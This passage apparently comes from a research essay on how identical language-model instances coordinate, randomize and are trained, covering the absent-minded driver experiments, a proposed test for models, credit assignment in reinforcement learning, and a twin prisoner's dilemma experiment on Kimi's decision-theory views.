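Experiments with real models show the same difficulty. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as to name a city. When told they would be rewarded for answering differently from their partner, two copies of one model still agreed 27 percent of the time, slightly more often than if each had picked at random from four answers. Two people agreed 3.5 percent of the time. When the reward was for matching, the models agreed 72 percent of the time and people 31 percent.

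Raising the temperature helped copies differ but made them worse at matching. Pairing different models had the same effects. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its reasoning but on average had little effect on the results.

In another experiment, telling a model that its partner was an identical instance made coordination worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can signal with a light, which doesn't affect the score, or remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal, which lowers the score by 5. A correct guess adds 10 to the pair's score and a wrong one subtracts 10. Removing the wall is the sensible choice because the players haven't agreed on what the light means. GPT-5.2 removed it about 75 percent of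 the time, but only about 5 percent of the time when told that its partner was an identical instance. Otherwise it turned the light on for both cats and dogs, relying on its copy to understand a signal that carried no information.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes the test that most closely resembles a shared job. Two instances of a Qwen model had ten steps to collect eight objects. At each step, both chose an object at the same time, without exchanging messages, and if they chose the same one, neither got it. The instructions told each instance to work out a division of labor from the scene and then take the part assigned to its role. The table shows how often the pair collected all eight objects.

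| What distinguishes the agents | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| The labels leader and follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

A higher temperature barely helped agents with identical prompts, while a single distinguishing label nearly solved the problem. Picking uniformly at random among the remaining objects would have worked much better than raising the temperature. Two agents doing this would avoid a collision 7/8 of the time with eight objects left and half the time with two. They would finish within ten steps about 98 percent of the time, but would still waste steps. Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents with the same probabilities can avoid a collision on the first step at most 7/8 of the time, and can finish in four steps without a collision at most 27 percent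 of the time.

Agents need both a label and a rule for using it. When the agents were labeled leader and follower but told only to reason and act as usual, they succeeded 41 percent of the time. Asking each agent to predict its partner's move and respond to it raised this to 73 percent. The predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time, because an agent that predicts its copy repeats its own reasoning and assumes that the copy will reason no further.

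### Random numbers, run numbers and rules

A designer can supply what the model lacks in several ways. The table compares them when they work as intended.

| Method | Payoff in the delegation example | Chance that exactly one of eight acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to randomize, and it always takes the likelier option | 1 | 0% |
| Give each call its own random number | 1.33 | 39% |
| Give each call a run number and a rule | 4 | 100% |
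| Use a rule based on a difference between contexts | Up to 4 | Up to 100% |

Choosing at random with a given probability is hard for a model, but easy if it receives a random number from outside. The brief might tell each call to delegate if its number, drawn evenly between 0 and 1, is below 0.667. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen models with at least 4 billion parameters could convert such a number into an evenly distributed digit. In Foster's experiment, models followed stated probabilities much more closely when they had a tool that returned random numbers. The tool did not reliably help them choose the right probabilities in the game, so the designer should also state the threshold.

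The number has to be new for each call. If the software writes one number into a brief that both calls receive, the calls share a draw and the delegation plan is worth 0.67. Gu and colleagues found a similar problem when Gemini models wrote and ran code to draw numbers. The code usually set no seed (the starting value from which a program computes its random numbers), and the environment that ran it apparently used the same seed each time, so separate calls got the same result. Using the current time as the seed mostly fixed this, but calls made at almost the same moment, as parallel samples are, could still favor certain numbers.

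A model may also misuse a good random number. In Foster's setup, the model could request up to four draws and decide how to use them. If each call in the delegation example drew again whenever its first number meant doing the work itself, it would delegate with probability 8/9 and the job would be worth 1.19. It is safer to have the software draw once and put the result in the brief, or make the choice itself.

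If no outside number is available, the model can try to make its own. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, told models to write a random string and then calculate their choice from it, for instance by adding up the character codes and taking a remainder. When two options had unequal target probabilities, this reduced the error by 92 percent for GPT-4o and 98 percent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But the strings are not very random, and Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that one Qwen model repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters in separate calls. Instances that write the same string and apply the same calculation will make the same choice.

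Guo and colleagues address this by having the model write two strings and compare them character by character, recording which comes later in the standard character order. A preference for certain characters affects both strings and largely cancels out. This method had the smallest error in 24 of 25 tests, but it can't help if separate calls repeat the same pair of strings.

With run numbers, instances don't need random draws, but the job depends on one particular instance. If number 1 crashes, nobody sends the refund. Still, if each instance crashes 5 percent of the time, the rule succeeds in 95 percent of jobs, compared with 39 percent for random draws. Having number 2 step in after a minute of silence adds a risk, because if number 1 was only slow, both send the refund. Two refunds also go out if a planner starts a replacement with the same number while the original number 1 is still running.

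In some jobs, instances have no run numbers, but a rule can use another difference between their contexts. Yuan and colleagues had two agents divide a set of objects and showed one of them the list in reverse order. Agents with ordinary instructions tended to take the first object on their own list, so reversing one list raised their success rate from 41 to 95 percent. When both agents had to choose the same object each time, the same change reduced their success rate from 97 percent to zero. An accidental difference can therefore help in one task and hurt in another, unless the instructions tell the agents when to use it.

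A rule also fails if the instances apply it differently. Many of the models that Hayler and colleagues tested tried to use alphabetical order to decide what the light meant. In English, alphabetical order pairs "cat" with "off" and "dog" with "on", but some models put "on" before "off", and in German the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*). Hayler and colleagues therefore wrote an instruction to reject any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, and the models then consistently removed the wall. But in Yuan and colleagues' collecting task, agents with this instruction succeeded only 57 percent of the time. Dividing work requires an arbitrary convention, such as giving the first half of the list to A0, so the designer should choose one and state it in full.

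Finally, the rule must be able to turn the difference into distinct roles. Suppose eight samples have random serial numbers, and each acts if its number is divisible by 8. Each sample then acts with probability 1/8, without knowing the others' numbers, and the chance that exactly one acts is again about 39 percent.

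## Testing whether choices match the plan

The 1997 symposium was a debate about what the driver should do at an intersection. Three laboratory experiments have since recorded what people do there. People usually remember a choice they have just made, and all three experiments had to deal with this.

### Two people at the two exits

Huck and Müller had two people play one driver, as in Gilboa's version of the problem. One person decided at the first exit and the other at the second, and both received the same payoff. Each had to decide without knowing which exit was theirs or whether their partner had already acted.

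The subjects came close to the planning-optimal policy when the experimenters kept reshuffling the pairs. When the same two people stayed together, one ended up exiting and the other continuing. Identical instances can't divide the roles this way, so the reshuffled pairs are a better guide to how instances would behave.

Subjects could have matched the plan without working it out. Exiting pays better when others exit too rarely and worse when they exit too often, so subjects who repeat whatever has paid off can drift to the plan's rate. Huck and Müller also didn't ask anyone for a plan, so their results can't show whether people depart from their own plans.

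Deck and Sarangi (2006) also object, in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, that subjects may exit less often than a lone driver would. Anyone who exits at the first intersection settles the outcome for both people, and some subjects may prefer to give their partner a say.

### Forgetting through overload

Deck and Sarangi tried to make individual subjects forget which road maps they had already seen. They gave 54 people at the University of Arkansas handheld computers, often in distracting places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second rounds, the subject saw a map with three payoffs and chose to exit or stay, while also matching a letter for 10 cents. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, with the first choice applying to the first exit and the second choice to the second exit. In a later memory test, subjects correctly judged whether they had seen a map in 7.53 of 14 cases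 on average, compared with 7 expected from guessing.

On one map, subjects earned $1 at the first exit, $5 at the second and $2 at the end of the road. These are the payoffs in the driver's problem with 1 added to each. The best policy is to exit with probability 1/3, but 65 percent of subjects took the first exit and only 22 percent drove to the end. On another map, the payoffs were $2, $5 and $3 and the best exit probability was 1/4, but 77 percent took the first exit.

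In a final phase without time pressure, subjects planned a route on each of four maps by making one choice that applied at both exits. On the first map described above, 54 percent of subjects planned to stay on the road but had earlier taken the first exit, and only 24 percent had ended up where they planned.

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, point out a flaw in this comparison. On each map, subjects made a single choice for both intersections when planning but a separate choice for each when acting, so only then could they exit at one and stay at the other. The best single choice on that map is to stay, which pays $2, while the best policy with separate choices averages $2.33. Someone who followed the best available policy in both phases would therefore wrongly appear inconsistent, because they would plan to stay but take the first exit a third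 of the time.

The flaw may not explain the whole gap, since 54 percent is well above a third. But that comparison assumes subjects would have planned to exit at the best rate if they could, which Deck and Sarangi did not measure. The five-second choices were also erratic. On a map that paid $1, $4 and $3, 36 percent of subjects took the first exit. When every payoff was a dollar higher, 64 percent took it, although the best policy was still to stay.

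### The same urn at both stages

Levati and colleagues removed the flaw by using the same random device for planning and acting. They recruited 144 students at the University of Jena, who earned an average of €35.40 for about two hours. For each map, the subject decided how many of 100 balls in an imaginary urn to mark "exit" and how many to mark "continue". The computer drew one ball at each intersection and put it back before the next draw.

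In the planning stage, subjects set one urn per map, which applied at both intersections. The 56 maps came from 14 sets of payoffs, each shown in four colors. In ten of the sets, the second exit paid the most, as in the driver's problem. In the other four, the best policy was either to always exit or to always continue. More than 90 percent of planned choices on those four were exactly right, so most subjects understood the task.

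In the action stage, each map came up twice among 144 decisions, with no time limit. Each time, the subject set a new urn for the current intersection only. Levati and colleagues ran this stage in four versions, with 36 subjects in each. In two versions, the first urn applied to the first exit and the second urn to the second, so forgetting depended on the large number of maps. Remembering a map seems to have changed choices by only two or three percentage points. In the other two versions, the computer matched the urns to the exits at random, so even a perfect memory could not help. In one version of each kind, subjects also guessed which exit they were at and bet on the guess.

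Subjects continued less often than they had planned, in every version and for all ten sets of payoffs. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level in 35 of the 40 comparisons. One set had payoffs of 0, 40 and 10 units, ten times those in the driver's problem. The best exit rate for that set is 33 percent.

| How urns matched exits | Subjects guessed their position | Planned exit rate | Exit rate when acting |
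|---|---|---|---|
| In order, so subjects had to forget | Yes | 22% | 56% |
| In order, so subjects had to forget | No | 23% | 47% |
| At random | Yes | 26% | 31% |
| At random | No | 20% | 24% |

Given the other rows, it looks like a coincidence that the 56 percent in the top row almost exactly matches the 5/9 from Piccione and Rubinstein's first review. In all ten sets, a driver who carries that review through continues two thirds as often as the best plan recommends. Averaged over the ten sets, subjects continued 69 percent as often as they had planned when they had to forget, and 85 percent as often when the computer matched the urns at random. Random matching best fits the theory's assumptions, because it sets the chance of being at the first exit to one half, but the drop there was less than half the predicted size.

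Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. With the driver's payoffs and random matching, subjects who guessed they were at the first exit continued 75 percent of the time, and those who guessed the second continued 59 percent of the time, although they could only guess correctly by luck. The same habit would explain a mistake on a map with payoffs of 50, 10 and 30, where the best policy is always to exit. Subjects planned to continue only 2 percent of the time but continued 23 percent of the time when acting, which makes sense only for someone who has already passed the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein's review doesn't predict this error.

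### Why the experiments do not settle the dispute

People depart from their plans in the direction Piccione and Rubinstein predicted. That doesn't make the departure rational, because both sides of the dispute agree on which policy is best when judged beforehand. People also make systematic mistakes in problems where nobody disputes the right answer.

The driver remembers his plan, but subjects who had set 56 urns were also unlikely to remember how they had set each one. Aumann and colleagues' advice to keep to a good plan therefore hardly applied to them, since they were mostly judging the problem afresh.

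Even a subject who remembered the best plan would have lost nothing by departing from it once. Each urn in the action stage governed one intersection, where exiting and continuing have the same expected payoff as long as the subject follows the plan at the other. Only departing at both intersections lowered the expected payoff, and the loss was small. With the driver's payoffs, moving from the best plan to an exit rate of 5/9 cost about one euro cent per map.

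For some payoffs, subjects did better by departing from their plans. On the map that paid 30, 50 and 10, the best policy is to continue 25 percent of the time. Subjects planned to continue 37 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the version, but when acting they continued only 28 to 31 percent of the time. Everyone planned before acting, so fatigue or practice might explain part of the gap.

### A test for a language model

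As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which language models make the driver's choice. The closest work is *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025), which tested whether OpenAI models could turn descriptions of 18 games into decision trees. The driver's tree was among the smallest, with two decision points and three endings. When asked directly for a file containing the tree, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each failed all five attempts. When the prompts first led GPT-4 through finding the information sets, it succeeded four times out of five. GPT-4o succeeded twice, and only when it could also correct its code after error messages. These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, but their failures suggest that a model may choose badly because it has misread the situation.

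Levati and colleagues' design is easier to run on a model than on people, because a fresh context replaces the overload. A test could have three steps:

1. Give the model a planning prompt that describes the job and its payoffs. It explains that software will call the same model up to twice with identical text, and that the job hasn't started. The model sets the number of "exit" balls out of 100, and the software will draw a new ball at each call.
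2. In a new context, give it an action prompt with the same description and payoffs. This prompt explains that the job is under way and that this is one of the calls, then asks for the number again.
3. Collect many answers to each prompt, every one in its own context, and compare the average exit rates.

Both calls in a job would receive the same action prompt, so one exit rate applies to both. Running the planning and action prompts in separate contexts also removes the effect of always planning first.

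The test must ask for the same form of answer when the model plans and when it acts. Asking for a number when planning and only "exit" or "continue" when acting would repeat the flaw in Deck and Sarangi's study. A model that can't randomize might recommend an exit rate of 33 percent and then always continue, and the difference wouldn't show whether it had changed its mind.

The action prompt must also make clear whether the number applies only to the present call or to every call with this text. If it applies only to the present call, the same tie makes every answer from 0 to 100 equally good for a model that expects the other call to follow the plan. If it applies to every call, the only best answer is about 33. The experimenter should use both wordings and report the results separately. A further condition that adds the plan to the action prompt would test whether the model keeps to a plan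 it can see, which Levati and colleagues' subjects mostly could not do.

The test gives a clearer result without randomness. In this version, the model is told that the software will use its most likely answer, so both calls will give the same answer. The best plan is then always to continue, so a model that answers "continue" when planning and "exit" when acting has abandoned its plan.

### How many answers the test needs

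Suppose the model's exit rate is 1/3 under the planning prompt and 5/9 under the action prompt. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed per prompt for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level:

[1.96 × √(2 × 4/9 × 5/9) + 0.84 × √(1/3 × 2/3 + 5/9 × 4/9)]² ÷ (2/9)² ≈ 77.3

That rounds up to 78. A simpler formula gives 75, and a correction for small samples raises the figure to 87. These numbers apply when each answer is either "exit" or "continue". The urn version needs no more answers than this, because a stated number of balls gives more information.

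The other mismatched combinations of beliefs and decision theory lead to exit rates closer to the plan, so they need more answers.

| How the model decides when acting | Exit rate | Answers per prompt to tell it from 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Piccione and Rubinstein's first review | 56% | 78 |
| Evidential decision theory with frequency beliefs | 47% | 194 |
| Causal decision theory with per-run beliefs | 26% | 565 |

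Detecting a gap as small as the one people showed with random matching, a rise from 26 to 31 percent, would take even more answers, about 1,280 per prompt.

All these figures assume independent answers. At temperature zero, 78 answers to one prompt will be nearly identical. At higher temperatures, the answers are independent draws, but they measure only how the model responds to that one wording. The test should therefore use many wordings. If each wording gets ten answers and half of the variation in answers comes from differences between wordings, the test needs about 430 answers, spread over 43 wordings, to provide as much information as 78 independent ones.

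### What would spoil the test

The page *absentminded driver* on the public wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, gives the exit probability of 1/3 for payoffs of 0, 4 and 1. A model that recalls this answer may give it under both prompts, so its choices would seem to match the plan. To reduce a similar risk, Deng and colleagues changed the payoffs of one known game and invented three new games. Here the experimenter can present the puzzle as a delegation job and use Levati and colleagues' ten sets of payoffs, whose best exit rates range from 25 to 75 percent. A model that answers 33 percent when the best rate is 75 percent is probably repeating the published answer. A capable model may still recognize the puzzle's structure, so the experimenter should check whether its reasoning mentions the driver and analyze those answers separately.

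Models randomize poorly, which doesn't matter when they only state a number, but then the test measures their judgment rather than their conduct. To learn what they would do in a real job, the experimenter needs additional runs in which each call acts. But if a model always takes the likelier option, these runs can't show whether it follows the plan or has settled on an exit rate of 47 percent, because with the driver's payoffs it will continue every time in either case.

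A model might also give the same answer whatever the payoffs are. In their card games, Kingston and colleagues found many decisions where a model's action did not depend on its situation, and they withheld belief scores from runs that could not support them. A test of the driver problem needs a similar rule, and Levati and colleagues' four sets with an obvious best action can serve as the check. If a model does not exit when exiting is always best, or does not continue when continuing is always best, its exit rate on the harder maps means little. Asking the model to draw the tree in a separate context would help show whether it misread the job.

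Finally, asking a model what it believes can change what it chooses. After writing that it is probably at the second exit, a model may act as if it were certain. Levati and colleagues found that asking people to guess made no substantial difference overall, but nobody has checked this for models. It is safer to ask for the probability and the choice in separate calls, and to include some calls that ask for both to see whether the exit rate changes.

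## What training teaches instances to do

If a model departs from the plan in such a test, its developer can try to train the plan into it. Training can serve as the planning stage because it happens before the job and adjusts one set of weights for every later call, so all calls with the same context follow the adjusted rule. The developer can also score a run by how the job turned out, without considering what any call believed about its position.

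The usual method is reinforcement learning. The developer runs the job many times, scores each run, and changes the weights so that actions with high scores become more likely and those with low scores less likely. Before changing the weights, most versions subtract the average score of a group of runs from each run's score, which reduces noise. An action's credit is the number that multiplies its update, and the policy a model learns depends on how the developer assigns credit.

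### Crediting every call with the whole run

Suppose a model already follows the plan and delegates with probability 2/3. Of 900 runs, 300 fail, 200 end in a good repair and 400 end in a poor one, for an average score of 4/3. Every call receives its run's score minus that average, which is −1.33 in a failed run, 2.67 in a good one and −0.33 in a poor one.

These runs contain 1,000 decisions to delegate, 200 in good runs and 800 in poor ones. They also contain 500 decisions to do the work, 300 in failed runs and 200 in good ones. Both actions receive an average credit of 0.27, so training favors neither and the model continues to delegate 2/3 of the time. If the model delegated half the time, the average credit would be 0.75 for delegating and 0.08 for working, and training would make delegating more likely.

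On average, these updates follow the slope of the planning payoff, so they stop at the driver's best plan. They amount to a causal review with frequency beliefs, but no call has to estimate its position, because longer runs contribute more calls to the count. Training also adjusts how often the model actually delegates, so the model doesn't have to turn a stated probability into a choice, which models do badly.

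However, the model has to try both actions during training. If it starts out delegating 99.9 percent of the time, a group of 16 runs contains a decision to do the work only about 3 percent of the time. In the other groups, the model learns nothing because every run scores 1. Even after successful training, the developer can lose the benefit by running the model at temperature zero, where it always delegates.

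In other problems, training can settle on an inferior policy. In the earlier example of two samples that need the same date format, agreeing on A is worth 1 and agreeing on B is worth 2. If b is the probability of choosing B, the slope of the expected payoff is 6b − 2. This is negative when b is below 1/3, so a model that starts there learns to always use A. Training the model on a few worked examples that use B, before reinforcement learning begins, could raise b above that threshold.

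### Dividing credit by the number of calls

Some training methods divide a run's update by its length, so that long runs don't dominate training. In the delegation example, dividing by the number of calls changes what the model learns. The figures here are calculations for that example, not results of a training run.

Let b now stand for the average score, which training subtracts, and compare the credit for delegating and for doing the work at each call:

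- If the first call delegates, the run has two calls, so the credit is halved to (4 − 3p − b) ÷ 2 on average. If it does the work, the run ends there and it gets the full −b. The difference is (4 − 3p + b) ÷ 2.
- The second call is always in a two-call run. Delegating scores 1 and working scores 4, so the difference is −3/2. A run reaches this call with probability p, so it contributes −3p/2.

The sum is (4 − 6p + b) ÷ 2. Since the average score b is 4p − 3p², this equals:

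2 − p − 1.5p²

The expression is positive below p = (√13 − 1)/3, or about 0.87, and negative above it, so training settles at that value. The job then fails in 13 percent of runs, ends in a poor repair in 75 percent, and ends in a good one in only 11 percent. The expected payoff is 1.21, compared with 1.33 under the plan.

This happens because a call that ruins a job by doing the work too early takes the whole penalty, while the two calls behind a poor repair share theirs. The first call's action therefore determines how much its credit is divided. A causal instance with per-run beliefs instead sets its weights before it considers an action, which is why its figure of 0.74 also differs from this result.

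| Which calls get credit, and how | Probability of delegating that training reaches | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Every call gets the run's score, with or without the average subtracted | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The same, divided by the number of calls, with the average subtracted | 0.87 | 1.21 |
| The same, divided by the number of calls, with nothing subtracted | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| The same, divided by the number of calls, with 1 added to every score | 0.50 | 1.25 |
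| Only the first call gets credit | 1 | 1 |
| Only the last call in each run gets credit, with the average subtracted | 0.33 | 1 |

The third row matches the plan only because a failed job happens to score 0. Adding 1 to every score doesn't change which plan is best, but it moves the result to 0.50. (The payoff in that row is on the original scale.) When every call gets the whole run's score, adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change where training settles.

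Training on single answers has a similar known bias. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, compares several answers to the same prompt. In its original form, it divides each answer's update by the answer's length in tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division. In the delegation example, calls correspond to tokens, and delegating makes a run longer. To keep update sizes steady, a developer can instead divide by the total number of calls in a large batch. Every call then has the same weight, and the model settles at 2/3 again.

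### Credit for planners and subagents

Working systems usually tell an instance whether it is the planner or a subagent. Because the two roles then have different contexts, the model can learn different rules for each, even if both use the same weights. The developer still has to decide how much of a job's success or failure to attribute to each role, because a careful subagent can work on a job that the planner ruined, and a planner can succeed despite a subagent's misleading report.

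One option is to train only the planner. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Delegation to Coordination* that the developers of Kimi K2.5 did this, holding the subagents fixed, and warn of a mismatch if the updated model later fills both roles. The delegation example shows an extreme case. If the second call stays frozen at the plan during training, the first learns to always delegate, and the job scores 2. If the developer then uses the new weights for both calls, both delegate and the job scores 1. Role labels would prevent this failure, but training the planner's behavior can still change how the same weights act as a subagent.

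Another option is to train both the planner and the subagents, and reward each according to the team's result. The earlier systems MATPO and WideSeek-R1 train them jointly. Wu and colleagues object to giving every agent the same team credit, because this rewards a subagent for a misleading report whenever the planner corrects it.

The paper's method, LEAD-RL, trains one set of weights as both planner and subagent on research questions. It scores only the final answer. The planner gets the team's credit, which is the run's score relative to other runs on the same question. A separate model labels each subagent's report as helpful, harmful or neutral. That model receives the correct answer, the brief, the report and the evidence the subagent found, but not the planner's final answer or whether that answer was right.

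| Judgment of the report | If the team did better than average | If the team did worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Subagent gets the positive credit | No credit |
| Neutral | Subagent gets the positive credit | Subagent gets the negative credit |
| Harmful | No credit | Subagent gets the negative credit |

If the judge is less than 80 percent confident, the report counts as neutral. The method then divides each subagent's credit by the number of subagents in the run that received credit.

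LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than joint training with shared team credit on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. It also shortened the longest chain of steps in a job by 24.5 percent, although speed didn't count toward the score.

The judge changes what training aims at, even though Wu and colleagues describe it as a filter on team credit rather than an extra reward. Suppose the team's credit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever a subagent reports. Shared credit would average zero, but with the filter, a report judged helpful gets 0.5 on average and one judged harmful gets −0.5. The subagent therefore learns to write reports that the judge rates as helpful, even when they make no difference to the answer. This is useful as long as the judge is right about which reports help.

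Dividing by the number of subagents could also bring back the bias from the delegation example. If the planner starts all its subagents at once, none of them can affect that number. But if a subagent's vague report leads the planner to start three more, it may share its penalty with them and bear only a quarter of it.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) compares the effects of crediting each role. Its method, SHARP, draws on the Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint payoff according to what each participant adds. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, accuracy started at 47.0 percent. It rose to 47.6 percent when only the planner got this credit, 48.0 percent when only the workers did, and 50.8 percent with the complete method. The complete method's gain is more than twice the sum of the other two. This fits the earlier file-naming example, where neither instance gains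 by switching schemes alone.

Training can also credit two decisions by the same planner separately. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a planner divides a task into parts, then decides how the workers should collaborate on them. Training samples several divisions and several collaboration plans for each. It credits a collaboration plan by comparing it with others for the same division, and judges a division by the average result of its plans. A good collaboration plan therefore isn't penalized because the task was badly divided.

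### Copies that earn separate scores

In all these jobs, the instances work toward one result. In an August 2026 experiment, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, each copy had its own score. The researchers used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against another instance with the same weights and prompt.

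In the basic game, each instance chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each earns 1 point if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 points and the other loses 1. Cooperating therefore lowers an instance's own score by 1 point and raises its copy's score by 2.

The researchers wrote 32 versions of the game. In half of them, a lone defector earned 10 points instead of 2. Some versions were stories, such as one about two market stall owners deciding whether to cut prices. Others hid the choice in a small writing task, such as writing a haiku that could either mention a river or not. None used words like "cooperate" or "prisoner", but Kimi reliably recognized the game.

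Training ran for 70 steps, until the model's behavior stopped changing. At each step, Kimi wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15, and gave it credit equal to its grade minus the group's average grade.

This grading favors defection in every mixed group. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating against any given opponent in the basic game. A defector also meets one more cooperator than a cooperator does, since no answer plays against itself. Its grade is therefore 17/15 points (about 1.13) higher than a cooperator's, however many of the 16 cooperate. If all 16 choose the same action, none of them gets any credit, so training never rewards a group for cooperating unanimously.

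The model learns to defect because training compares two actions while holding the opponents' policy fixed. All 16 answers come from the same weights, so an answer that cooperates faces no more cooperative copies than one that defects. In a large group where 90 percent cooperate, a cooperator earns 0.8 points and a defector earns 1.8. The defector is ahead before training subtracts the average, so the subtraction isn't the cause. But each update changes the policy of every copy, so the model's average score in the basic game falls toward zero as it learns to defect.

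The researchers expected this from theory. They cite Bell and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that when rewards depend on the policy as well as the action, certain learning agents that explore enough can only settle on policies typical of causal decision theory.

The same kind of learning finds the best plan in the delegation example because both calls share one payoff. It would also teach cooperation in the basic game if each instance received the pair's total. Cooperating would then subtract 1 point and add 2, for a gain of 1 whatever the copy does. In the versions that give a lone defector 10 points, the pair's total is highest on average when each instance cooperates with probability 9/16. That policy earns each copy an average of 2.53 points, while always cooperating earns 1. The best shared policy therefore includes some defection in half the prompts, but the experiment's grading trained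 the model to defect far more often than this policy does.

A developer could also grade whole policies instead of single answers. In the discussion below the post, commenters suggest making many slightly different versions of the weights and letting each play against itself. In the basic game, a version that cooperates with probability c earns c points on average, so the most cooperative version scores highest.

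Meulemans and colleagues propose a more fundamental change. Standard methods treat an agent's policy as separate from the world it predicts. Their agents predict their own actions along with everything else, which leads them to reason evidentially and lets them cooperate with a copy. Their proof covers idealized agents whose hypotheses include the true description of themselves and their world, a setting far from how developers currently train language models.

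### How defection changed Kimi's views

The researchers also tested whether training on these games changed Kimi's opinions about decision theory in general. They asked Kimi for its favorite theory 1,000 times before training and 1,000 times after. The trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the untrained one to choose causal decision theory.

They then used DTBench, a set of questions about situations where an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents do or what someone has predicted. The standard case is Newcomb's problem. Someone can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and another containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million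 is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already inside.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the two parts of DTBench. The 407 capability questions ask about things that have right answers, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, including what the model itself would choose. Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the capability questions, and Cooper checked all of them independently. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that random guessing would get 40 percent of the capability questions right. Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent of them right.

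On the attitude questions, 24 of Kimi's answers switched from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 switched the other way. One more switched from agreeing with neither theory to the causal answer. Only 3 of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, so the change had spread well beyond the trained game. Of the rest, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were games in which both players gain most by taking a risk together, and 3 were abstract questions. The trained model still got just under 90 percent of the capability questions right, so the change had little effect on its understanding of the theories.

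The researchers present this as a demonstration that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple environment and a design that would show the effect with few resources. They think developers are very unlikely to train a commercial model on games so close to the prisoner's dilemma. In more ordinary work with several agents, the pressure toward causal reasoning may be much weaker and noisier, although the total amount of training may be much larger. They have no good estimate of the overall effect, and other training might easily override it.

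The researchers also suggest remedies to test. A model could choose the policy it would want every instance with its context to follow, then carry it out. In the basic game it would always cooperate, so training would have no defections to reward. But if a lone defector earned 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75 percent of the time. A model that can't randomize reliably would drift from this policy, so they propose giving it an outside source of random numbers.

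### The theories that current models endorse

Without such training, more capable models tend to favor evidential over causal answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, reports this pattern for the company's recent models on DTBench. A model also agrees more with evidential decision theory when it uses more computation to answer.

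These models may favor functional decision theory over evidential decision theory. Many of them reason about the functional theory, which recommends choosing as if you were setting your decision procedure's output everywhere it runs. This is close to Wei Dai's proposal for the driver. When the Kimi researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, each chose functional decision theory all 100 times.

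DTBench can rarely distinguish evidential from functional decision theory, because the two agree on almost all of its attitude questions, as members of the DTBench team explain in comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a blog post about an earlier Claude model. Some questions also measure things other than a model's view of decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to follow causal decision theory, and the model has to decide whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could also think that no warning is necessary.

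Anthropic found 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a close relative would recommend. In 90, it concluded that the functional answer matched the evidential one, and it chose that answer every time. In the other 12, it concluded that the functional answer matched the causal one, and it chose that answer in 10. The model made these classifications itself, because no expert had labeled the questions for functional decision theory.

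### What a model endorses and what it does

A model that endorses functional decision theory may not act on it. In one of the 12 transcripts, Mythos 5 recognized the problem from a published paper, named the paper, recalled the answer it defends, and then gave that answer. This shows that the model knows the literature, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do in an unfamiliar job with a truncated brief.

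A model's stated views also depend on how the question is worded. After training, Kimi agreed in 18 of 20 samples that it is irrational to cooperate with a copy in a prisoner's dilemma, up from none before. But it never agreed, before or after training, that LessWrong recommends irrational behavior in the same game. In its reasoning, it came to accept the forum's view that cooperation is rational. One commenter on the Kimi experiment suggests that models may similarly endorse functional decision theory partly because people who ask about the subject tend to favor it.

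Models can respond differently to two problems with a similar structure. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reports that major models recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but its pilot results suggest that cooperating with a copy is less popular. In the coordination experiments described earlier, telling a model that its partner was an identical instance did not reliably help, although a model that consistently chose the best shared policy should have benefited.

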